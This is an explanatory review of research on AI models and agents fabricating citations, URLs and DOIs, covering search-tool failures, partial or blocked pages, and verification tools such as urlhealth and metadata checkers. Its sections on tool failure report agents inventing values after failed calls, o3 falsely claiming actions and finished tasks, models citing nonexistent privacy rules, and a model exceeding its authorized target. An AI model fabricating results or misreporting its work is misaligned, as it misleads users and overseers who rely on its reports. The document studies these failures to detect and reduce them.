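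Google's agent had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, which had a rate of only 4.8%. The agent cited about 113 URLs per question, compared with 41 for OpenAI's. Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect either system, but they suggest that Google's agent may combine patterns from the pages it has retrieved into addresses that don't exist, and that OpenAI's may be limited to URLs it has visited.

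The four OpenAI models had no stale URLs, which is odd because search indexes contain some dead pages, so a model that copies from search results should cite a few. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written the dead URLs without retrieving them. But a technical quirk could produce the same pattern. For example, if a system adds tracking text to the end of each URL, the address might not match the archive's record.

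A second test covered 168,021 URLs from the search tools' records when GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered expert questions in 32 fields. An automated check found that 8.2% of the URLs were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Because the URLs didn't come from the text that the models wrote, they can't show whether a model made anything up. The 8.2% is more useful as a baseline for how often URLs from a search tool fail an automated check before a model could alter them.

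### How many were really invented?

We can't call these fabrication rates lower bounds, as Rao and colleagues do, without knowing the size of two opposing errors. Gaps in the archive raise the rates, but the rates could also be too low if some of the pages that refused automated visitors have invented URLs, which is part of the case for calling them lower bounds. When Rao and colleagues opened 383 of those URLs in a real browser, nearly all led to a working site, but 84% of the pages were still blocked, so the test couldn't establish whether they existed.

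The study by Amani and colleagues gives some idea of how much the gaps in the archive matter. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the search results behind the answers, and added the controlled experiment with 1,000 prompts. They then ran much the same archive test separately on cited URLs that were in the search results and those that weren't.

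| Source of the answers | Cited URLs | Not in the search results (%) | Judged fabricated, in the results (%) | Judged fabricated, not in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 168,510 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 87 of 8,930 |
| Claude users | 5,668 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 8 of 259 |
| Grok users | 1,950 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 534 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,790 | 0.0 | 1.8 | – |
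| Grok-4.3 | 4,406 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 of 42 |

The URLs from the search results serve as a control group, because the search tool supplied them and the model can't have invented them. The test still judged up to 2.0% of them fabricated. Most of these are presumably real pages that nobody archived. An error of that size would explain a good part of the 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study, but not much of the 13.3% for Google's agent, unless that agent cited unusually obscure pages.

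Only about one in 1,900 of the ChatGPT users' URLs was both missing from the search results and judged fabricated. Of the URLs that weren't in the results, 89% opened. Many of these led to Wikipedia, whose addresses are easy to reconstruct. Some may have come from users pasting URLs into the chat rather than from the model's memory.

Newer ChatGPT models also seem less likely to cite URLs from outside their search results. Such URLs made up 7.3% of cited URLs for GPT-4o, 1.5% for GPT-5 and 0.1% for GPT-5.2, but 2.5% for the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering.

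These low rates suggest that the range of 3% to 13% is too high for ordinary chat with current models. But they come largely from everyday questions, and ChatGPT cited about four URLs per answer on average, so a 2026 agent writing a report with a hundred links might not do as well.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues tested whether a cited reference is right and whether the source supports the claim. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

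To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited areas and sampled up to five claims per answer. A judge model searched for each cited source, read the full text where it could, and assessed the reference and the content separately. A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed on either. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. In programming, an answer failed if it contained an invented package or function.

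| Area | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search (%) | With search (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, no search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

On research papers, web search cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. These rates include more than fabrications, because the judge was strict and could fail a real paper cited with the wrong year. The share of claims with unsupported content fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

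Wrong references and unsupported claims overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the rate of wrong references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the rate of claims whose reference is correct but doesn't support them.

| Model, research papers | Wrong reference (%) | Right reference, unsupported content (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
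| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2-thinking's wrong references but barely changed its share of unsupported citations. For Claude Opus, search halved that share. Fan and colleagues noticed that GPT tended to cite research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. If GPT couldn't open the PDFs, it was describing the papers from extracts and memory. Citing encyclopedic sources makes a claim easier to support, though a reader who wants the original study may prefer GPT's source.

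The legal results are less encouraging. Search lowered the rate for Opus by about 12 points but didn't visibly help GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate rose slightly. That rise probably means little, because changing how much the model reasons moved its rate by up to eight points in no clear direction. Even without search, legal questions had much lower rates than the other two cited areas, perhaps because many of them depend on well-known cases and rules that the models learned in training. Fan and colleagues took 200 of the 250 legal questions from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues of commercial AI tools for legal research. Opus and GPT-5.2-thinking are general-purpose models, so their results don't carry over to products that search a legal database.

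Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. When models discussed research papers without search, each repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from its first answers in later ones. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the most (34 of 166) and DeepSeek's reasoning model the fewest (16 of 433). Once an invented reference is in the conversation, the model can copy it like any other text. An agent could also reuse a reconstructed DOI from its notes, because it has no obvious way to distinguish that DOI later from one it found on a page.

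A separate experiment used 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and some about real but obscure ones, such as artworks from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One asked for the DOI of a paper with six citations. The models were more likely to guess about obscure artworks and papers than about invented ones, where they more often declined to answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains a few traces of an obscure paper, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but none of an invented one. This fits the earlier evidence that recognising a name can switch off a model's default refusal. The result also means that people who test a chatbot by asking about a made-up paper may trust it too much.

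### Working links and unsupported claims

Other tests of agents also find that a link can work and lead to a relevant page without supporting the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links opened and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. But only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited claims passed a fact check against the page.

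The true share of supported claims is probably higher than measured, because the fact check was strict. A citation at the end of a passage was treated as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including any that were the model's own commentary. The relevance judge was also given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact-checking judge had the same limit, it would have rejected claims supported only further down the page. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

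Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92% of links still worked. They attribute the drop to information overload, which fits what happens when AI-Q merges many documents. But agents that search more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support.

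More steps don't always make things worse. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 published survey papers into research questions, collected reports on them in July 2025, and measured how often a cited statement matched the page it cited.

| System | Cited statements that match the source (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.9 |
| o3 with search tools | 31.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 72.9 |
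| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search tools | 73.7 |

OpenAI's agent ran on o3, so the large gap between the first two rows suggests that the software and training around a model matter a lot. The comparison is a little unfair to the plain models, which could use their tools only five times per question. Under the same limit, Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as the agents but wrote far fewer cited statements.

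Li and colleagues count invented links together with real pages that don't support the claim, so they give no separate fabrication rate. In one clear fabrication they describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a nonexistent ResearchGate page about counting bus passengers. Its address had a nine-digit number followed by the words of the title, the usual mix of a learnable pattern and an arbitrary number. In another report, OpenAI's agent linked to a real paper but credited it to Kulkarni, who had written a different paper on the same subject. The agent seems to have taken the link from its search and the name from memory.

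Outright fabrication was also rare in two 2026 tests of research agents. *BizSage* (2026) reports its developers' own test of their business research system, which produced no fabricated citations among 894. One rival system produced five and another produced two. About 40% of one rival's valid citations came from unrelated fields, so checking only whether its citations existed would have made that system look almost perfect.

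Jeong tried to open 4,863 citations from biomedical agents, and only 0.7% didn't open. But 15.9% of the rest didn't support the claim, or 10.6% with a judge model from a different company. The 0.7% is weak evidence that agents rarely invent PMIDs, because PMIDs are numbered so densely that an invented one usually opens some record. The 15.9% combines two errors that need different remedies. In the vaccine example, the agent gave the wrong PMID for the right study. In other cases, an agent may have copied the right number but misread the paper. Jeong doesn't separate these errors, so the results don't show how much search reduces mismatched identifiers.

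The evidence is clearer for the other outcomes. Search makes fabricated URLs and invented papers much rarer, but it adds some stale links from outdated indexes. Unsupported citations fall less or not at all, so they make up a larger share of the remaining errors. In GPT-5.2-thinking's research answers, they outnumbered wrong references by less than two to one without search and by about seven to one with it. They are also the hardest error to measure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation to the passage in the source and also assesses the source's reliability.

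## What does an agent do when it cannot find or open the source?

Recent agents usually report the failure when a tool returns a clear error message. They do much worse when the tool seems to have worked but returned part of a page, an irrelevant result or a placeholder. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with broken databases and business software. Only a few experiments tested agents with a source that had been removed or had never existed.

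### Five kinds of failed retrieval

Suppose a user asks for a particular vaccine trial and the agent can't retrieve it.

| Situation | Honest answer | Typical false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no search tool | It can't search, so any identifier comes from memory and needs checking | A list of links, presented as though the agent had looked them up |
| The tool returns an error | The search failed, so the agent can't say whether the trial exists | An answer from memory, presented as a search result |
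| The result list is empty | These searches, in these places, found nothing | No such trial exists |
| The agent has only a snippet, or a paywall blocks the page | The link is real, but the agent has read only the extract | A summary of the full paper's methods and results |
| The source doesn't exist | No trace of it turned up, and the user's details may be wrong | An invented identifier, often with invented findings |

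The brownie links from o1-preview are an example of the first row.

When a search returns nothing, an agent can't always tell whether the trial doesn't exist, the query had a typo or the index doesn't cover the journal. "I searched PubMed for this title and found nothing" is true in all three cases, but "this trial doesn't exist" is more than the search can establish. If a reasonable search would have found the trial, either answer is a false not-found, but the first at least helps the user decide what to try next.

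The reading tool in *MuninAI* makes finer distinctions between failures. It reports whether it read the document without finding the answer, couldn't extract the text, matched several documents, found the document outside the part of the collection it was searching, or couldn't obtain it. Only the first result is evidence about what the document contains. A user or operator may be able to fix the other four problems.

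### Missing images and broken browsers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares o3 with its successor, gpt-5-thinking, on tasks that lack something the model needs. For one test, OpenAI removed all the images from a benchmark of questions about charts. For another, it gave the models browsing tasks with broken tools. The table shows the percentage of answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or what it had done.

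| Test | o3 (%) | gpt-5-thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the charts | 87 | 9 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47 | 17 |

OpenAI says o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished, or made up past experiences. The browsing test is the closest of the three to the case of a missing source, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the deceptive answers included an invented link.

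The improvement may not carry over to other kinds of failure, because OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on very similar tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that have no proper answer, the share the model correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related result for a newer model. When given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But this test measures overreach, and a model could pass it and still invent a source, since inventing one doesn't require unauthorized access.

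### Failures that look like results

Whether a model reports a tool failure depends heavily on whether the tool itself reports it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every tool call fail. They wrote 1,024 questions and based their main results on the 688 that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without warning that the tool hadn't properly supplied one, or declined for a made-up reason.

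| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | ok | 45.3 |
| Corrupted characters | ok | 23.3 |
| Outdated or unavailable information | ok | 18.6 |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0 |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1 |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 |
| A server error | error | 0.0 |
| A timeout | error | 0.0 |

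The 45.3% is less alarming than it looks, because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model repeats the redaction mark as though it were the balance, which would fool few readers. Still, the contrast with the last two rows is clear, and the overall rate was 14.1%.

An agent may still fabricate an answer after getting an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, with faults planted in the tools. Across 2,100 runs, the agents got the right answer in 45.6%, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least (5.5%), followed by Llama-3.1-70B (18.7%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (19.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (25.9%).

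Agents fabricated most often when the data was partial, in 38.3% of runs. They also fabricated in 15.3% of runs where the system denied them access to a file, and in 14.7% of runs with a timeout. These rates are probably higher than in the Gemini experiment because the agents could try other tools after an error, which gave them more ways to reach a wrong answer.

Kaynar and colleagues also use "fabricated" broadly, to include presenting partial data as complete. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the right figure was $48,750. To test whether the content of a tool's response affected how often agents fabricated, they changed only what the tool returned at the same point in a task. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

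Both experiments concern tools in general. For an agent looking up sources, the closest equivalent to half a table is seeing only a paper's abstract or a search snippet.

### Pages that only seem to open

Agents that fetch web pages often get a page without the content they need. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched thousands of pages in October 2026 with a simple program that downloads a page without running its scripts. About a fifth of the pages that came with status code 200, which normally means the request succeeded, didn't contain the main content. Some had only menus and an empty frame, and others asked visitors to prove they weren't robots. A language model labelled the pages, and a review of a sample suggested that its labels somewhat overstated the problem.

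The results were worse for 4,795 URLs cited as sources in experts' questions and answers. The program got code 200 for 52.1% of them, but 23.2% of those pages were unusable, so it got a usable page for only about 40% of the URLs. Sites refused the program outright for another 25.7% of the URLs. Four sites (Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) accounted for two-thirds of the robot checks and block pages that arrived with code 200. MDPI and BioMed Central publish open-access papers, so an agent may be unable to open an article that people can read for free.

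A full browser opens more pages than the simple program, but the median page took 19.7 seconds to load, compared with 1.6 seconds. A page that won't open even in a full browser may well exist. Rao and colleagues used a full browser to retry 600 cited URLs that had given an unclear response, and found that only 11% were dead.

An agent that checks a URL it invented may also wrongly conclude that the page exists, because some sites send code 200 even for missing pages. Zhang requested random paths that had never existed, and 13.1% of the sites that replied did this.

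Zhang measured what the web returns but not what agents write afterwards. An agent that receives a robot check may recognize it and say so. However, if agents treat half a web page the way they treated half a table, many of their summaries of sources will describe text they never received.

### When a search finds nothing

An empty result can lead an agent to deny that something exists. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models empty or malformed results from 12 business tools. Singh counted 56.6% of the 396 valid answers as fabrication, defining it broadly enough to include answers that merely state "no transactions found" as a fact. One answer counted as fabrication because it said there was no profile data for a user, while another counted as honest because it said the model couldn't retrieve the profile. Similarly, telling someone "there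 is no such paper" would discourage them from looking elsewhere, while "I couldn't find it" would not.

Models occasionally invent a reason as well. When Singh added a line about privacy and security to the instructions, 15 of 380 answers blamed a privacy or similar rule that didn't exist, compared with 1 of 396 without it. Most of these concerned medical records. An agent that never found a paper could presumably blame copyright in the same way, though Singh didn't test that.

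Search tools normally return the closest matches, however poor, so the agent gets no sign that the source is missing. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool reports failure instead. They built a search index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and deleted the articles that answered each question, along with any other passage containing the answer. The tool then returned either its five best remaining passages or a short message that it had found nothing reliable.

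The table gives the results for 257 real Google queries. The last three columns show what the agents did after that message.

| Agent | Declined, ordinary results (%) | Declined, after message (%) | Right from memory (%) | Wrong or hedged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 90.7 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 17.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
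| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 92.6 |

The rows don't all add up to 100, presumably because some runs ended without an answer. The figures for wrong answers are upper bounds, since a program scored the answers by matching text.

The message worked very well for the two Qwen models but barely affected the newest Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, and Opus was right about as often as it was wrong. Search-R1, a smaller model trained specifically to search, behaved worst. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen, in one case after four consecutive messages that the search had failed.

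How often Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer depended heavily on the wording of the message. It declined 25.3% of the questions after an empty list, 34.2% after the explanation, and 69.6% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". When the tool returned irrelevant passages with a warning that they might be unreliable, Haiku declined 17.5%.

Opus 5.5 responded more to its general instructions than to the tool. When told to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence, it declined 21.4% of the questions, even with ordinary search results. But most of the answers it withheld were correct. Its correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Like Opus 4.8 in the reference test by Topaz and colleagues, it seems to have become more cautious without getting much better at recognizing its own mistakes.

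Answering a factual question from memory can be useful and isn't necessarily dishonest. It becomes a problem when the answer needs a citation, because the agent must then omit the citation or reconstruct one. Chandradevan and colleagues didn't ask for citations, so their results can't show which the newest models would do.

### Removed and invented papers

*MuninAI* reports a test in which an assistant with web access received 80 nonexistent DOIs and descriptions of 20 nonexistent papers. The assistant declined to answer in 98 of the 100 cases with Qwen3.6, in all 100 with Qwen3.8 and in at least 72 with gpt-oss-20b, which often stopped without writing anything.

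*MuninAI* also reports no fabricated local citations in these 300 attempts, but the scoring program looked only for DOIs that belong to papers in the research group's own collection. It would have missed a DOI that leads nowhere or to a paper outside the collection. The high rates of declining are better evidence, since an assistant that gives no answer has little opportunity to invent a citation. The test did not include the same models running outside the system, so it can't show how much of the good behaviour is due to the software around them.

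In the other test, the researchers took 50 questions that each depended on a single paper, switched off web access and removed the papers from the collection. The assistant declined to answer most of the questions it had answered correctly with the paper present: 28 of 32 with Qwen3.6, 24 of 27 with Qwen3.8 and 16 of 20 with gpt-oss-20b. Across the three models, it gave four wrong answers to these questions. It probably helps that the software requires the reading tool to quote a supporting sentence or report that it found none.

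This caution also led the assistant to decline between 30% and 42% of the 50 questions, even with the right paper in the collection. In some of those cases, the assistant presumably failed to find an answer that was there.

### Invented content in research reports

In ordinary use, nobody removes a source on purpose, so it is harder to tell when an agent is hiding a failed search. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 deep-research reports into 14 types. The most common was "strategic content fabrication" (18.95% of failures), in which an agent writes professional-sounding content without factual support. The second most common was failing to gather enough outside information (16.30%).

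These two types tended to occur together, which fits the idea that agents invent material to fill gaps left by poor searches, though this is only a correlation. The category includes unsupported terms and methods as well as references, and 18.95% is a share of failures, not reports, so the figure can't be converted into a rate of invented sources.

### What makes fabrication more likely

Some instructions lead a model to answer even when it has nothing to report. When Sethi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the value the tool returned, fabrication rose from 8.4% to 14.0%. The same change raised the rate by 6 to 17 percentage points in three other models. None of the standard instructions they examined in nine frameworks for building agents covered what the model should do if a tool fails. CrewAI's instructions, which contain the strongest demand for a final answer,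 led to dishonest answers in 24.7% of cases, compared with 13.4% for LlamaIndex's in a similar test.

A required DOI field creates a similar problem, because a model that must supply a DOI and doesn't have one tends to make one up. *MuninAI* gives this as a reason for letting its assistant request a paper by title as well as by DOI, but doesn't report how often it happens. The worst result is an invented DOI that belongs to another paper. The reading tool then opens that paper and quotes it accurately, and every later step runs normally on the wrong source.

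Requiring a fixed number of sources probably has the same effect on an agent whose searches find too few, but the evidence, such as Niimi's request for exactly five papers, comes from models that couldn't search. None of the tool experiments included a user who rejected an honest "I couldn't find it" and asked again, so they can't show whether an agent would eventually invent a source.

Repeated failure doesn't seem to cause agents to fabricate, at least in tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Kaynar and colleagues found that when a fault persisted, agents that retried a failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% when they retried once or not at all. But this comparison mixes different faults. When a tool returned partial data, agents saw no error to respond to, and those runs fall mostly in the low-retry group. When the system clearly denied access, the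 fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. An agent that is hours into a long report could behave differently.

Written reasoning reduces fabrication somewhat. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Telling the agents never to invent data lowered the rate to 13.7%, but didn't help with partial data, where the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

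The most effective instruction in these experiments gave the model a specific way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a line before each answer stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. With CrewAI's instructions, the same addition cut them from 28.3% to 6.1% on questions reserved for the final test. But every tool call in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" and declined to answer would have had a perfect score.

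## Which checks catch a fabricated identifier before a reader relies on it?

Four kinds of check can catch a bad identifier, and each catches errors the others miss. In the vaccine answer, for example, an agent named the right trial but gave the PMID of an ophthalmology study. A link checker would pass the PMID because it opens normally, but comparing the citation with PubMed's record would show the mismatch.

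| Check | What it establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the identifier open something? | The identifier exists | A working identifier for the wrong source |
| Does the record match the description? | It belongs to the work described | A real paper that the agent never looked up |
| Did the agent retrieve it in this session? | The agent had it from a search, not only from memory | A retrieved source attached to the wrong claim |
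| Does the source support the claim? | The citation does its job | A source that is itself wrong |

All four checks compare the answer with something outside the model. Asking the model whether a citation is real is a poor substitute. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, a fabricated case, was real, and the answer was yes.

### Does the link open?

Rao and colleagues released a small link checker, urlhealth, along with their study of cited URLs. PyPI's *urlhealth*, the program's page in the main public index of Python packages, gives the steps:

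1. Send the server a HEAD request, which asks for a page's status without its content. If the server answers with code 405, 403 or 501, request the page itself.
2. If the code is 200, label the URL live.
3. If the code is 404, look for the URL in the Wayback Machine. Label it dead if the archive has a snapshot, and likely hallucinated if it has none.
4. If the server sends any other code or the connection fails, label the URL unknown.

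"Dead" here means a stale link, and "likely hallucinated" means a probable fabrication. Step 2 passes every mismatched identifier and any invented path on a site that returns code 200 for missing pages. A live link can still be unsafe, because outsiders can register web addresses and software package names that models tend to invent.

urlhealth classifies both invented domains and real domains that have closed down as unknown, because neither has a server to return a 404. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a model that cited a government site from memory after the site had gone offline. The Wayback Machine might have distinguished that site from an invented domain, but urlhealth checks the archive only after a 404.

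### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues gave three models urlhealth as a tool and asked each of them 435 of the expert questions from their earlier test. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could check and replace links while they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an answer first and checked it in a second turn, because Google's interface didn't allow both tools at once.

| Model | Broken before (%) | Broken after (%) | Live (%) | Stale (%) | Likely fabricated (%) | Unknown (%) |
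|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 78.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 88.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 79.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20.2 |

The last four columns are shares of all the URLs each model proposed with the tool available. They don't quite match the "after" column. For example, GPT-5.1's stale and fabricated links add up to 2.4%, but its "after" rate is 0.6%. The model may have dropped some of the links it proposed, which could explain this gap but not why Claude's total is lower than its "after" rate.

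The "before" column is also uncertain. It appears to come from the earlier test, which counted every URL in the search tool's records, about 46 per question for GPT-5.1. With urlhealth, GPT-5.1 proposed about 11 per question. Some of the improvement may come from comparing every URL a search returned with the few a model chose to cite.

Between 10% and 20% of the URLs remained unknown, mostly because sites block automated visitors. If about 11% of these are dead, as in the earlier full-browser test, another one or two percentage points of the links are broken, which is more than the "after" column shows. In that test, 47.7% of the URLs with failed connections were dead, compared with 0.3% of those where the server refused access.

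A model also has to act on the link checker's results. In a preliminary run with the small model gpt-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still broken. The model called the checker but kept proposing URLs that it had flagged, and 48 fabricated URLs remained through up to 14 rounds of correction. Software that deleted flagged links would avoid this problem.

The experiment didn't measure whether the replacement links were relevant. urlhealth accepts any working page, including a site's home page, so a model could replace an obviously broken link with a live one unrelated to the claim. That would be worse for the reader, who would at least have noticed the broken link.

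### Does the record match the description?

A metadata check looks up an identifier in a catalogue such as Crossref or PubMed and compares the record with the reference. Comparing titles would probably have caught the 21 DOIs that led to unrelated articles in the test by Linardon and colleagues.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that comparing just the author, venue and year is enough to detect when a model has used the wrong paper's record. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. All 17 hallucinated references that *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found in computing education papers had some invented authors, but the full author list is a less useful check because models often invent coauthors for real papers too.

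Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote don't make this comparison. As *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out, they store invented references alongside real ones. The paper introduces a free tool that looks references up in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested CheckIfExist and four similar tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems with 33, such as wrong titles, mismatched authors and DOIs that didn't work.

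| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47 |

The two best tools caught nearly all the problem references but also flagged about half of the real ones. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the tools may rank differently on other documents. But the false alarms were too common to be due to chance.

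Many false alarms start when software misreads a reference list in a PDF. Others come from errors in the catalogues. In *Testing Our Foundations*, many suspicious references were real but had damaged publisher records, often because of special characters, as in the surname Chesñevar. *MuninAI* reports that three of 16 records checked from a major scholarly database listed the wrong authors.

Databases cover court cases much less completely than academic papers. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), legal citations were unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones. The fabrication rate for legal citations was only 17.87% under neutral prompts, partly because the study didn't count unverifiable citations as fabricated. Failing to find a case is therefore a reason to suspect it was invented, but not proof, because some real cases can't be found either.

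Software can also use the catalogue record to correct a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 931 papers. A program called clibib fetched the record for each paper, and the model then revised its entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong. That figure was 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to search, call clibib and write the entry in one process.

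The two-step results are probably better than the method would achieve in practice. The program looked papers up by the URL or DOI in the benchmark's own data, which somebody asking for a DOI wouldn't have. Clibib had also supplied much of the answer key. Even with these advantages, the method fully corrected only 2 of the 14 entries that described a different paper, compared with 57.9% of the entries with one or two errors.

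### Why so many flags are wrong

Even a much better checker would raise a lot of false alarms, because most references are real. If 5% of 1,000 references are fabricated, a checker that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 48 fabricated references and 19 real ones.

| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 19 | 66.5 |
| Passed | 2.5 | 931 | 933.5 |
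| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 66.5 flags, 47.5 are correct, or about 71%. If only 0.5% of the references were fabricated, which is closer to the rate in published papers, about 19% of the same checker's flags would be correct. With 5% fabricated and CheckIfExist's error rates from the test above, about 9% of flags would be correct.

A flag is therefore a reason to look at a reference, not to reject a paper. According to Ansari, GPTZero's software flagged the citations it couldn't verify in the NeurIPS papers, and people then checked each one. In the example, a person would have to look at about 67 references instead of 1,000, and two or three fabricated ones would still get through.

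### Did the agent retrieve the source?

An agent's software can keep a log of search results and opened pages, and another program can check whether each cited identifier appears in the log. *MuninAI* does this after every answer, flagging URLs and papers that no tool returned. It also flags a citation such as "Smith et al." if the surname doesn't appear in that turn's results.

The same log can reveal an invented DOI that belongs to another paper, even if the agent quotes that paper accurately. The DOI appears in neither the user's question nor any earlier result, so *MuninAI* treats it as a possible fabrication.

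Some tests of agents now use browsing records too. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) checks that cited sources appear in the agent's browsing history. *AgentHeal* (2026) counts a source as opened if the log contains its address or the address it redirected to. Including redirects matters for DOIs because a DOI link forwards to the publisher's page, so a program that looked only for identical addresses could flag a correct DOI.

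An identifier that isn't in the log may still be right, since in the study by Amani and colleagues, most links from outside the search results did open. The check is therefore better at finding links that need another look than at finding fabrications. It works only if the log leaves out the model's own notes, because a DOI that the model reconstructed in its notes would otherwise count as retrieved.

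### Taking the typing away from the model

Developers can avoid much of this checking if the model never writes an identifier. The search software numbers each result and stores its URL. After a claim, the model writes only the result's number, and ordinary software replaces it with the stored URL.

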